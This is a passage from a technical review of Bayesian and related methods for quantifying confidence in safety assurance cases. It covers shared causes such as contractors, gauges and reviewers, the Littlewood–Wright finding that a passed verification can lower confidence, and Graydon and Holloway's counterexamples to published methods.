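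They convert arguments written in the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases. A claim A with a single premise B gets confidence p × g(B), where p is confidence in the inference. If B and C are alternative lines of support, with q as confidence in the second inference, they use noisy-OR without a leak:

g(A) = p × g(B) + q × g(C) − p × q × g(B) × g(C).

With p = 0.9, q = 0.7, g(B) = 0.8 and g(C) = 0.7, the result is 0.857.

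If A needs both premises, B and C, they use their own version of noisy-AND. Full confidence in both gives A the average of p and q. Losing confidence in B multiplies this average by 1 − p, losing confidence in C multiplies it by 1 − q, and losing confidence in both sets it to zero. With this rule as the network's table, the figures that gave 0.857 give about 0.52.

The last term of the noisy-OR formula multiplies g(B) by g(C), which is correct only if the two premises are independent. The table behind the formula does not require independence. If B and C had a common parent, network software could use the same table and would get a different answer than the formula gives. The limitation therefore comes from the conversion, which does not add a common parent.

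A rule from Guiochet and colleagues can partly make up for this. It turns a context box in the notation into an extra premise of the claim it accompanies. In the example of the four software modules translated by one compiler, "the compiler is sound" can be attached as a context to the claim about all four. With every weight at 1, confidence in that claim is 0.9 × 0.98⁴ = 0.830, close to the 0.843 from the network with the compiler as a common parent. This works only if the assessor's 0.98 for each module already assumes a sound compiler. Even then, the arrows would be wrong for learning from experience, because finding an error in one module would not lower confidence in the compiler or in the other three modules. Graydon and Holloway add that many context boxes contain only a label, such as a document's name, which cannot be true or false.

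Guiochet and colleagues have applied the method to a rehabilitation robot, using a network of 65 nodes. They intend it mainly to find weak points, by varying each input from 0 to 1 while holding the others fixed. In the example that gave 0.857, setting g(B) to zero lowers the result to 0.49 and setting g(C) to zero lowers it to 0.72, but setting both to zero lowers it to zero. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify combinations of changes, and a shared cause would produce such a combination.

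### One argument, two translations

The shutdown system from the earlier sections can show what a conversion leaves out. Take two of its subclaims, that the specification covers every condition and that the program does what the specification requires. A review supports the specification claim and a set of tests supports the program claim. A mirror of the tree looks like this:

```
    Review sound?              Tests sound?
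          |                         |
          v                         v
  Specification claim         Program claim
      supported?                supported?
              \                 /
               v               v
              Parent claim supported?
```

In this graph, the review and the specification claim are each independent of both the tests and the program claim. The analyst has therefore made four assumptions of independence between the branches, none of them deliberately.

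Now suppose that one contractor did both the review and the tests.

```
             Contractor careful?
              /               \
             v                 v
    Review sound?              Tests sound?
          |                         |
          v                         v
  Specification claim         Program claim
      supported?                supported?
              \                 /
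               v               v
              Parent claim supported?
```

The four assumptions now hold only once the assessor knows whether the contractor was careful. One other assumption does not change: given the state of both subclaims, the parent claim does not depend on the review, the tests or the contractor.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the contractor is careful with probability 0.8. A careful contractor produces sound work on each task with probability 0.95, and a careless one with probability 0.5, so each piece of work is sound with probability 0.86. Sound work supports its subclaim with probability 0.95, and unsound work never does, so confidence in each subclaim is 0.817. The mirror uses the same 0.86 and 0.95, so both graphs give the same confidence in each branch on its own.

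| How the parent claim depends on the subclaims | Mirror of the tree | With the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Either is enough | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Equally weighted average | 81.7% | 81.7% |

As with the compiler, the shared cause raises confidence when the argument needs both parts and lowers it when one is enough. The last row shows that the mean of a weighted average depends only on the means of its parts, however closely they are related. Under a rule like the one that Denney and colleagues use, adding the contractor would change the spread of the result but not its mean, apart from small effects of cutting off the distribution at 0 and 1. An analyst who looked only at the mean might conclude that the dependence did not matter.

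The graphs differ much more once someone learns that the review was unsound. In the mirror graph, confidence in the program claim stays at 81.7%, because no path connects it to the review. With the contractor in the graph, the probability that the contractor was careful falls from 80% to 29%, and confidence in the program claim falls to 60%. Even the weighted average would then differ between the graphs.

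### Which proposals model a shared cause

| Proposal | What the graph follows | Node with effects in more than one branch |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Development process | Yes: complexity of the problem, quality of the requirements |
| SERENE | Properties of the system | Possible, but absent from the idiom described above |
| Guo | Quality of the requirements | Possible: staff, complexity of the problem |
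| Denney and colleagues | Argument | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Argument, step by step | The procedure does not call for one |
| Hobbs and Lloyd | Argument | The procedure does not call for one |
| Guiochet and colleagues | Argument | No, although a context can partly replace one |

Of the seven methods, only the nuclear network definitely models a shared cause. Denney's and Guiochet's methods definitely copy the argument's tree structure. The other four classifications are less certain because they rest on Graydon and Holloway's summaries. Judging by those summaries, Zhao's method and Hobbs and Lloyd's also copy the tree, while SERENE and Guo's method allow shared causes without clearly including any.

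An analyst who uses a tree-copying method can still add a shared node by hand afterwards, as in the contractor example. The node is easy to draw, but the analyst has to know that the same contractor did both jobs, and the argument these methods start from may not record that.

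## Recording shared people, tools and test equipment

In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) propose recording who and what produced each item of evidence. Their proposal responds to an incident in which someone discovered, after a company had issued a safety case, that test equipment used during verification had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment. Those tests supported claims throughout the argument, which had no means of linking them. Hobbs and colleagues also note that if an investigation finds that a verification engineer lacked the proper training, that engineer's other work is in doubt, as is whatever else the same assessor approved.

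Engineers have long had to reconsider safety cases after they are issued. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* lists new regulations, new evidence and design changes as reasons, and attributes the trouble many engineers have to the lack of a method for tracing the effects of these changes. Hobbs and colleagues want to look for problems before the company issues the case. If much of the argument depends on one engineer's ability to operate one device, the company can check that engineer's competence or have a colleague check the work.

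### The railway example

The example is an invented but realistic safety case for a train control system. The system reads the train's speed, its position and its latest permission to proceed, then applies power or brakes. An independent monitor makes a coarser calculation and stops the train if it detects an unsafe command. A stationary train is a hazard to others, so the case has to cover reliability as well as safety.

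The argument has 58 claims, 5 strategies (nodes that explain how a claim divides into narrower ones) and 42 items of evidence. It calculates confidence with noisy-OR and noisy-AND, as in Hobbs's earlier work with Lloyd. The new element is a set of records attached to each item of evidence:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prime | The person who produced the evidence |
| Approver | The person who approved it |
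| Equipment | Serial number of any equipment used |
| Review type | A full review, or only a confirmation that people followed the right process |
| Submission and approval | Date and time of each |
| Type | Formal, semiformal or informal |
| Pages | Length of the document |

A separate program searched these records for suspicious patterns. Hobbs and colleagues list three: documents approved unreasonably fast, documents nobody approved, and people who approved many documents within a short time. When the program found one of these patterns, it looked for the same person's other approvals, reduced confidence in all of them and recalculated confidence in the top claim.

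One warning concerned a 29-page verification report that Jane Green had approved 2 hours and 52 minutes after its submission, or about six minutes a page. The record did not mark this as a confirmation review, so the program treated it as a full review and flagged the time as too short, though some reviewers would consider it ample. Green had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

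A sensitivity analysis that varies one input at a time, like the one Guiochet and colleagues use, can miss a weakness that appears only when several inputs decrease together. Analysts can use the records of shared people, tools and test equipment to choose which combinations to try.

### A what-if test and a hidden cause

The figure of 67.68% comes from a what-if test that lowers several inputs together. The test includes no probability that Green is unreliable, so the figure does not mean that she is probably careless. A Bayesian network can include that probability by giving her reliability its own node, and it can do the same for a piece of equipment.

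Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, provide a simple model of this second kind. The assessor does not know whether an instrument is fully reliable or fully unreliable. If it is fully reliable, its reports are always true; if it is fully unreliable, it gives a positive report with the same probability whatever the truth.

Suppose engineers used the same pressure gauge to test a switch and a valve in the shutdown system, and the parent claim is true only if both parts work.

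```
 Switch works?       Gauge sound?        Valve works?
       |              /        \              |
       v             v          v             v
     Switch test passes?      Valve test passes?
```

In an example with invented numbers, two parts are tested with the same gauge. Each part works with probability 0.7 before testing, and the gauge is sound with probability 0.9. A bad gauge passes any part, working or not, with probability 0.9. Both parts pass their tests.

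| Gauge | Probability | Both tests pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.9 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.441 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.081 |

The products add up to 0.522, so the probability that the gauge is sound is now 0.441 / 0.522, or 84.5%. If it is sound, both parts work. If it is bad, the test results are not evidence about the parts, so the probability that both work is still 0.49. Confidence in the parent claim is therefore 0.845 × 1 + 0.155 × 0.49, or 92.1%. Confidence in each part alone is 95.3%.

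For the what-if test, the analyst starts with 95.3% confidence in each part and multiplies the two figures to get 90.9%. To represent doubt about the gauge, the analyst lowers both figures to 70%, the confidence in each part before testing. The product is then 49%, a relative fall of 46%.

| Question | What-if test | Network |
|---|---|---|
| How confident are we in both parts now? | 90.9% | 92.1% |
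| How confident would we be if the gauge were bad? | 49% | 49% |
| How likely is it that the gauge is bad? | No answer | 15.5% |
| If the valve turns out to be faulty, how confident are we in the switch? | 95.3%, unless the analyst decides to doubt the gauge | 70% |

The two methods agree on the second question only because the analyst lowered the inputs by the right amount. Halving both would have given a fall of 75%. In the last row, the network uses the faulty valve as evidence about the gauge. The gauge passed the valve, and in this model only a bad gauge can pass a faulty part, so the switch test is worthless too. The what-if test gives the right answer once someone suspects the gauge, but it gives the analyst no reason to suspect it.

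When a company chooses what to check first, it needs to consider how likely each shared item is to be faulty, as well as how far confidence would fall if it were. A newly calibrated gauge used in every test could cause a large fall in a what-if test and still deserve less attention than a worn gauge used in three. Likewise, a reviewer who approved most of the reports may be a lower priority if she was given them because she is the company's best reviewer.

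A network can also estimate how much a remedy would help. If engineers had used a separate gauge for each part, with the same probabilities, confidence in the parent claim would be 92.6% instead of 92.1%. The difference is much larger if a gauge proves to be bad, in which case confidence would fall to 67% with separate gauges and to 49% with a shared one.

Where both tests concern the same claim and both reports are positive, Bovens and Hartmann show that two instruments give more support than one used twice whenever

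(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1/2,

where r is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. Any gauge that is more likely to be sound than bad satisfies this condition.

Calibration fits the same model. Bovens and Hartmann represent it as a set of reports on facts the assessor already knows, with every report depending on the same reliability node. In the gauge example, a correct reading on a part known to work would raise confidence in the parent claim only from 92.1% to 92.8%, because a bad gauge would probably pass that part too. A correct reading on a part known to be *faulty* would raise it to 99.1%. A what-if test could show that the gauge is worth checking, but not that checking it on a faulty part is so much better than checking it on a working one.

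The network needs more judgements than a what-if test, because someone has to estimate how likely the gauge is to be bad and how a bad gauge behaves, then do the same for every other shared person or tool. A what-if test needs only the records and an amount by which to lower the inputs, so a program can run it on every name and serial number in the case. An analyst could use the test to find the few shared factors worth giving their own nodes in the network.

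### Ratios and false precision

Hobbs and colleagues expect two objections to putting numbers on confidence. Experts find it hard to give consistent and accurate figures, and software can turn several rough estimates into a result such as 73.3662625% when "about 75%" would be more honest. They reply that their method treats the initial figures as rough starting points to vary, and compares ratios of confidence instead of absolute levels. On this reading, the Green result means that confidence fell to about a third of its earlier level.

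The reply works well for an argument that needs all its parts. If confidence in the parts multiplies, and the analyst cuts confidence in n of them to a fraction d of its former value, confidence in the whole falls to dⁿ of its former value, whatever the initial figures were. The initial figures do matter when one part can make up for another. Suppose a report gives 90% confidence in a claim, and doubting its reviewer halves this to 45%. If a separate line of support gives 20% confidence on its own, overall confidence in the claim falls by 39%. If it gives 80%, overall confidence falls by only 9%.

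The ratio also depends on how far the program lowered the doubted inputs, which Hobbs and colleagues do not report. In an argument that needed ten of Green's reports, cutting each by about 11% would reduce confidence by 67.68%, while an argument that needed only one would require a cut of 68%. The result is therefore too uncertain to justify two decimal places, and it is useful mainly for comparing Green with other people in the same case, provided that the program treated them all alike.

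### What to record, and how

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their study. They found entering the records by hand tedious, especially the dates and times. They call the list of possible shared factors "potentially endless", since a flaw in a supplier's quality control could affect every piece of equipment it sold, and the supplier's own suppliers could matter too. They also say the method still needs a trial on a real safety case, preferably one with more than 105 nodes.

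Hobbs and colleagues have not compared the search's warnings with real failures, so nobody knows whether fast approvals predict bad evidence. Faulty equipment prompted the work, but the three patterns they list all concern approvals, and the result they publish is about a reviewer. Reviewers could also defeat the search easily. Hobbs and colleagues imagine one who avoids a warning by waiting a couple of days before approving an unread report.

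The tedium may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Companies already keep documents in configuration control systems, which store names, dates and versions, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest linking each item of evidence to its entry there. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that creates evidence items from the reports of three verification tools. Each item records the method, the claim and the outcome, including failures. *OntoGSN* (2025) stores an assurance case and its linked documents as a graph that software can query. If the graph included serial numbers, one query could find every test that used a particular gauge.

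Deciding what to record is harder. The railway records have no field for which version of the system the engineers tested, although a change of version can affect many results at once. *SoK* (2026), which examines product evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security, reports that a new build mid-evaluation can invalidate weeks of recorded tests. Some version records give a number that nobody can match to the firmware the laboratory received. Other shared factors have no identifier to record. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that incident monitoring, revising the safety case and taking an AI system offline may all depend on the same budget, team and research insights.

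Herd and colleagues note that several metrics often rely on the same dataset or AI model, which violates the independence that some of their formulas assume. They leave the representation of shared information sources to future work.

In *SCAFFOLD*, Cho and Gupta (2026) propose fuller records for reusable "skills", the scripts and procedures that AI agents save for later use. Each item of evidence would list its evaluator, the versions tested, the context, time, result and known limitations. Links between items would show why two judgements might be dependent, for example because the same model wrote a skill, inferred its specification and judged the results. Cho and Gupta warn that a missing link does not prove independence.

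They also use the records to decide which tests to repeat after a change, as the company with the uncalibrated equipment had to do. In their constructed example, an invoicing skill has passed twelve checks, three of them on tax calculations, when a new software library changes how the system rounds tax. Only the three tax checks need repeating. If each check costs k, and maintaining the records and doing any extra integration tests costs h, the method saves 9k − h, so it is worthwhile only if h is less than 9k.

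This calculation assumes that the map of dependencies is complete. Cho and Gupta give a counterexample in which a backup passes its tests because the file exists and its checksum is correct. A database upgrade then makes the backup impossible to restore, but the records still support the old result because nobody listed the ability to restore as a condition. Cho and Gupta have not yet tested the proposal in an experiment.

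## When supporting evidence lowers confidence

In the gauge example from the previous section, the switch's pass alone gives 96.3% confidence that the switch works. When the valve then passes on the same gauge, that confidence falls to 95.3%. Sound gauges pass 70% of parts and bad ones pass 90%, so each pass is also slight evidence that the gauge is bad.

Evidence raises confidence in a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, given everything else the assessor knows. Good test results usually meet this condition, but they can fail to if a shared cause, such as a bad gauge, makes good results likely even when the claim is false. Littlewood and Wright found that this effect can be large enough for a second, successful line of argument to reduce confidence in the claim it is meant to support.

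### A network for testing and verification

The example is an argument that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The argument has two legs, meaning separate lines of argument for the same claim. One leg is a series of tests, and the other is a formal verification of the program against its specification. Using two legs is based on an analogy with parallel systems, which are at least as reliable as their best component. An engineer might therefore expect two legs to give at least as much confidence as the better leg alone.

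| Variable | Meaning | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Is the specification correct? | none |
| O | Is the test oracle correct? | Z |
| S | The system's probability of failure on demand | Z |
| T | Do all the tests run without a failure? | S, O |
| V | Does the system pass verification? | S, Z |
| C | Does the assessor accept the claim? | T, V |

Three statements of conditional independence define this graph, and all the others follow from them:

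- Given Z, O is independent of S and V.
- Given S and O, T is independent of Z and V.
- Given T and V, C is independent of S, Z and O.

Littlewood and Wright study the case in which both legs succeed and the assessor accepts the claim. A system with failure probability s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ if the oracle is correct, and always passes if the oracle is incorrect. If the specification is correct, a perfect system (s = 0) passes verification with probability 1 − α, and an imperfect one passes with probability ξ. If the specification is incorrect, every system passes verification. Littlewood and Wright call their assumptions about incorrect oracles and specifications conservative because they make a bad system as likely as possible to pass.

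The model has twelve parameters. Three fix the joint probabilities of a correct specification and a correct oracle. Two give the chance that the system is perfect, one for each state of the specification. Four set the shapes of two beta distributions, which describe how likely each failure probability is for an imperfect system. The remaining three are α, ξ and n. The parameters must make high failure probabilities more likely when the specification is incorrect.

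Littlewood and Wright derived a formula for doubt in terms of these parameters instead of entering numbers into software, as most analysts would. The formula also covers single legs, because setting n to 0 removes the tests and making a pass certain removes the verification. An analyst can't mechanically combine two single-legged models into the two-legged one without judging how the assumptions behind the legs are related.

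### Two examples with opposite results

The table gives the parameters and results for two of their examples. The second leg cuts doubt to about a third in one example, but undoes much of the first leg's reduction in the other.

| | Second leg helps | Second leg harms |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and oracle both correct | 0.25 | 0.99965 |
| Only the specification correct | 0.40 | 0.0000055 |
| Only the oracle correct | 0.25 | 0.0000119 |
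| Neither correct | 0.10 | 0.000328 |
| Chance of a perfect system, correct specification | 0.5 | 0.0097 |
| Chance of a perfect system, incorrect specification | 0.4 | 0.0069 |
| Beta parameters, correct specification | 1, 999 | 0.0082, 0.0448 |
| Beta parameters, incorrect specification | 1, 999 | 0.0807, 0.0192 |
| α | 0.01 | 0.124 |
| ξ | 0.04 | 0.0000049 |
| n | 4,602 | 10,006 |
| **Confidence before any evidence** | 80% | 80.0% |
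| **After verification alone** | 88% | 96.6% |
| **After tests alone** | 88% | 99.96% |
| **After both** | 95.5% | 96.7% |

The favourable example depends on an unusual assumption. Its oracle is correct with probability 38% if the specification is correct and 71% if it is not, so the two errors tend to avoid each other. Littlewood and Wright describe the covariance between the two as 0.075, but by their own definition these probabilities give −0.075. Elsewhere they expect the dependence to be positive. Their formula gives quite different results if the dependence changes while the overall probabilities of a correct specification (0.65) and a correct oracle (0.5) stay the same:

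| Dependence between the two errors | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, as published | 12.4% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| None | 12.6% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive, equally strong | 12.9% | 12.0% | 9.1% |

With positive dependence, the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds. In one of their own examples with positive dependence, doubt falls even less, from 7.4% with tests alone to 6.2% with both legs.

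The dependence matters even more if verification never makes a mistake when the specification is correct. In another example, the specification is wrong with probability 0.2. Doubt after both legs is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

### Why a passed verification can do harm

In the unfavourable example, adding the verification raises doubt about the claim from 0.037% to 3.3%, although the verification alone would have raised confidence from 80% to 97%. The probability that the specification is wrong explains the increase in doubt.

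| Evidence | Doubt about the specification | Doubt about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034% | 20.0% |
| Tests | 0.042% | 0.037% |
| Verification | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Both | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Littlewood and Wright explain the result mainly through the tests. A long run without failures makes a bad oracle slightly more likely, and a bad oracle tends to go with a bad specification, so the tests weaken the contribution of the verification. This effect is small in their figures. Passing verification itself raises the odds of an incorrect specification more than a hundredfold, because every system passes against an incorrect specification but only about 0.85% pass against a correct one. That rate is low because fewer than 1% of systems in this example are perfect, and imperfect ones almost never pass against a correct specification.

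Before the tests, this extra doubt about the specification lowers confidence less than the verification raises it by ruling out most bad systems. After 10,006 tests without a failure, hardly any bad systems remain to rule out, so the doubt has the larger effect. The tests can do little to offset it, because the oracle is also wrong in about 96% of the cases where the specification is wrong.

Tests can also lower confidence without any verification. In one example, confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. A system built from a correct specification has an average failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, which comfortably meets the claim but should still produce about seven failures in that many tests. The chance of seeing no failures is about 0.7% with a correct oracle and 100% with an incorrect one. The lack of failures therefore raises the probability that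 the oracle is incorrect from 0.6% to 47%, much as uniformly low scores might raise doubts about a test of an AI model's capabilities.

This effect is milder with less extreme numbers. In the example where both legs together leave 6.2% doubt, the calculated doubt is lowest after about 3,500 tests, and further tests without failures slowly raise it towards 6.5%. These later tests are mostly evidence against the possibility that the system fails very rarely. Such a system would meet the claim, but it would eventually fail a test if the oracle were sound.

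Littlewood and Wright searched for a case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, even though each alone would raise it. They found none and suspect that it cannot happen in their model. But the tests can add almost nothing. In one example, 19,921 successful tests alone would raise confidence from 59% to 71%, but after a successful verification they raise it only from 67.018% to 67.025%. The verification has already excluded nearly all the bad systems built from a correct specification. Nearly all the bad systems that remain were built from a wrong specification, and for those the test oracle is almost always wrong too.

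### A toy version

In a smaller example of the reversal, with invented numbers, a system has a 0.5 probability of being safe. Its specification has a 0.9 probability of being good, whether or not the system is safe. The testers and verifiers both rely on that specification.

| Specification | System | Prior probability | No test failures | Passes verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | safe | 0.45 | 1 | 0.30 |
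| good | unsafe | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| bad | safe | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| bad | unsafe | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 |

Multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence, then dividing the total for the safe rows by the total for all four, gives these results:

| Evidence | Calculation | Confidence that the system is safe | Probability of a bad specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 10% |
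| Verification | 0.1825 / 0.2725 | 67% | 34% |
| Tests | 0.5 / 0.5545 | 90% | 18% |
| Both | 0.1825 / 0.22795 | 80% | 41% |

A safe system passes verification with probability 0.365, averaged over the two states of the specification. Before the tests, an unsafe system passes with probability 0.18, so a pass raises confidence that the system is safe. The tests then eliminate nearly all the unsafe systems with good specifications. Most of the unsafe systems that remain have bad specifications and pass easily, with an average probability of 0.83. An unsafe system is now more likely to pass than a safe one, so a pass lowers confidence.

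Yet the pass would raise confidence if the assessor knew whether the specification was good or bad. After the tests, it would raise confidence from 99.0% to 99.7% if the specification were good, and from 50% to 51% if it were bad. Overall confidence falls because the pass more than doubles the probability that the specification is bad, in which case confidence is much lower.

The reversal also occurs only if the two legs share a weakness. Suppose the tests depend on a separate oracle, which is good with probability 0.9 independently of the specification. Each leg alone gives the same confidence as before, but both together give 95% instead of 80%.

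The mechanism is largely the same as in Littlewood and Wright's example. In both cases, a pass is strong evidence of a bad specification, and the tests are useless exactly when the specification is bad. The toy version leaves out their assumption that a bad specification also makes the system more likely to be bad. That assumption lowers confidence further in their example, but the reversal happens in the toy version without it.

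### Defect or correct reasoning?

If the toy model's probabilities are right, the lower figure is correct for an assessor who knows that the system passed verification, and the assessor cannot return to 90% by ignoring the pass. A developer could exploit this by leaving the verification out of the safety case, so that a reader who saw only the tests would be more confident than the full evidence justifies.

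It is harder to say whether anyone should accept such inputs. In the toy example, verification lowers confidence only if a system passes more easily when its specification is bad. If 30% of systems with bad specifications passed, the same rate as for safe systems with good specifications, verification would raise the post-test confidence slightly, from 90.2% to 90.7%. If more than about 32% passed, it would lower confidence. A specification that omits difficult requirements could well be easier to satisfy. One that contains a wrong requirement might not be. If the programmers made their program follow the wrong requirement, passing might be about as easy as with a good specification.

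Littlewood and Wright admit that their conservative assumptions, under which every system passes when the specification is wrong, may exaggerate the effect, but they think it would persist if those assumptions were relaxed somewhat. They also doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs in their unfavourable example, in which the assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct yet sees a substantial probability that the system fails nearly every time.

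Less extreme beliefs can produce a smaller reversal. Littlewood and Wright plot results for a specification and an oracle that are each correct with probability 0.8. They find that a passed verification lowers confidence after successful tests when the correctness of the two is very strongly correlated, "perhaps implausibly" so. By their formula, the reversal begins at a correlation of about 0.63. At that correlation, the oracle is correct with probability 93% if the specification is correct and 30% if it is not, which does not seem implausible for testers who work from the specification. Rushby (2008), in *Bayesian Belief Nets*, a set of slides about the same network, uses 99.9% and 5% as sample figures for these two probabilities. With Rushby's figures and the other parameters unchanged, doubt rises from 8.5% after the tests to 10.0% after both legs.

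The type of claim matters too. Littlewood and Wright prove that tests without failures cannot lower confidence that a system is *perfect*, either alone or after a passed verification. A perfect system passes every test, so an imperfect one can never be more likely to produce a clean record. Rushby's summary, that the paradoxes disappear for claims of perfection, goes further than the proofs, because a perfect system can still fail verification. Suppose that a specification is correct with probability 0.5, that 90% of systems built from a correct one are perfect, and that no others are. Suppose also that verification against a correct specification rejects half the perfect systems and all the imperfect ones, while every system passes against an incorrect specification. A pass then lowers confidence in perfection from 45% to 31%.

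An earlier analysis by Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, did not reveal the problem. They calculated bounds on confidence for several two-legged arguments. In one, a testing leg gives at least 81% confidence and a verification leg at least 90%, and together they give at least 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. When two testing legs share the same weakness completely, the second leg neither raises nor lowers confidence.

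Their calculation keeps doubt about each assumption at its starting level, regardless of the evidence. If doubt about the specification stayed at 10% in the toy example, confidence would be 94% after the tests and 95% after both legs, instead of 90% and 80%. The second leg then looks reliably helpful, but only because a passed verification can no longer cast doubt on the specification.

Littlewood and Wright remain neutral on whether experts assessing real systems hold beliefs that would produce a reversal. They had not expected the result when they built the model, and they take their surprise as a warning against trusting the output of a network that nobody has analysed in this way. Their counterexample gives the assessor a reason to examine the inputs, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong, unlike the counterexamples other critics have aimed at particular methods. An assessor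 who finds it absurd that a passed verification should lower confidence can revise the probabilities that produced the result, while one who still believes those probabilities has a good reason to check the specification.

### Repeated tests with one instrument

Bovens and Hartmann found a similar reversal for scientific hypotheses. In their model, a hypothesis has several testable consequences, each with probability p if the hypothesis is true and a lower probability q if it is false. As before, r is the probability that the instrument is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. A second positive report about the *same* consequence always raises confidence in the hypothesis. A second positive report from the same instrument about a *different* consequence raises it only if

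(1 − r) × a × (p + q − a) + p × q × r > 0.

Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50%, with r = 0.5, a = 0.9, p = 0.3 and q = 0.05. One positive report raises confidence to 56%, but a second, about another consequence, lowers it to 53%. The consequences are rare even if the hypothesis is true, so a reliable instrument would seldom give a positive report. Two positive reports therefore lower the probability that the instrument is reliable from 50% to 5%.

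The formula in the previous section implies that two positive reports about a single consequence can give more support when they come from one instrument than when they come from two, if r and a are both low. Because an unreliable instrument in the model gives random reports, its reports would often conflict, so repeated agreement suggests that the instrument is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that bad evidence in science seldom behaves this way. A researcher who repeats a flawed statistical calculation will get the same wrong answer. In Claveau's version, a bad source has a fixed bias towards either positive or negative reports. The table shows how much this matters when the hypothesis starts at 50%, both r and a are 0.2, and a reliable instrument directly detects whether the hypothesis is true.

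| Positive reports | A bad instrument answers at random | A bad instrument has a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One | 69% | 69% |
| Two, from separate instruments | 84% | 84% |
| Two, from the same instrument | 88% | 69% |

With a fixed bias, repeating the test adds nothing, and separate instruments are always better than a single one. Claveau also considers sources that share only some of their weaknesses, such as two physics experiments that use the same particle beam but different detectors. Making such sources more independent can weaken the support they give, but only if each has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable.

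In practice, a biased source may sometimes report against its bias, and a reliable one may make random errors. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, allows for both. It finds that repeating a study with the same source gives more support than using a separate source only if a positive result from a biased study would be stronger evidence than one from an unbiased study. For example, if an unbiased drug trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, a biased trial that always detects a real effect would need a false-positive rate below 6.25% for repetition to give more support. Osimani and Landes put this threshold at 21%, but they calculate it from the rates for a *negative* report.

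*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model because, in that model, a long run of agreement from one instrument never looks too good to be true. In Littlewood and Wright's model it can, as the example with 17,921 tests shows.

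## Counterexamples to the methods, and the replies

Anyone who accepts Littlewood and Wright's probabilities has to accept the surprising results that follow from them. Graydon and Holloway looked for a worse kind of failure, in which a method gives a result that no sensible assessor would accept. Of the twelve methods they studied, five use Bayesian networks, six are based on Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one takes weighted averages. The methods come from fifteen papers, and a journal version of the study followed in 2017.

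For each method, they tried to reproduce its original example and then varied it until the output looked implausible. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They argue that one implausible result is enough to show that nobody can rely on a method in every case, although one plausible example can't show that it works in general. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods, including three of the five that use Bayesian networks.

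| Network method | Change to the example | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | Confidence in safety falls from 90.0% to 86.4% | Values in a probability table |
| SERENE | The severe failures become the frequent ones | The network does not change | Lost joint information |
| Denney and colleagues | A critical part fails too often | Confidence falls from "high" to "medium" | Averaging |
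| Guo | None | No counterexample | The example has no probabilities |
| Hobbs and Lloyd | None | No counterexample | The claims are too unclear to vary |

### A hazard list that hardly matters

In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The assessor is 90% confident that they have. The argument's premises must also be adequate, which depends on whether the engineers' list of hazards is complete.

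| Is the hazard list complete? | Could engineers obtain more information about hazards? | Probability that the premises are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 |
| No | No | 1 |

The example treats everything else as certain. If c is confidence that the list is complete and h is the probability that more information is obtainable, then

confidence in safety = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × h × (1 − c)).

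Graydon and Holloway give h as 85%, but their results follow only if h is 20%. If h were 85%, confidence in safety would fall to 74.7%, not 86.4%. Both figures are far too high for an assessor who has almost no trust in the hazard list, and the formula can never give less than 72%.

The fault is in the table, whose last row treats an incomplete list as perfectly adequate if nobody could have found out more. This makes no sense as a judgement about safety, though it might be reasonable if the network measured whether the engineers had done their best. If both entries for an incomplete list were 0.1, the same graph would give 9% in the pessimistic case. Zhao and colleagues call the table "very arbitrary" and say that experts should discuss such values in practice.

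A defender of the method could therefore reply that the numbers were badly chosen. This reply succeeds as a defence of the graph. Graydon and Holloway anticipate it and warn that a defender could dismiss every bad result in this way. Their warning still counts against the method as published, because an analyst who follows its only example will copy the fault.

Another possible reply is that 0.1% is an extreme value and that the method may work well in ordinary cases. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could be useful despite failing in rare cases, but they want studies showing that it is. Here, the formula is linear in c, so the network is as insensitive in ordinary cases as in extreme ones. With h at 20%, every 10-point fall in confidence in the hazard list lowers confidence in safety by only 0.36 points.

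### Two systems with the same network

Graydon and Holloway invented two systems, each with four ways of failing, to test the SERENE fragment, in which safety depends on the frequency and severity of failures.

| Frequency of failure | Severity in the good system | Severity in the bad system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁵ | 10³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10³ | 10⁵ |
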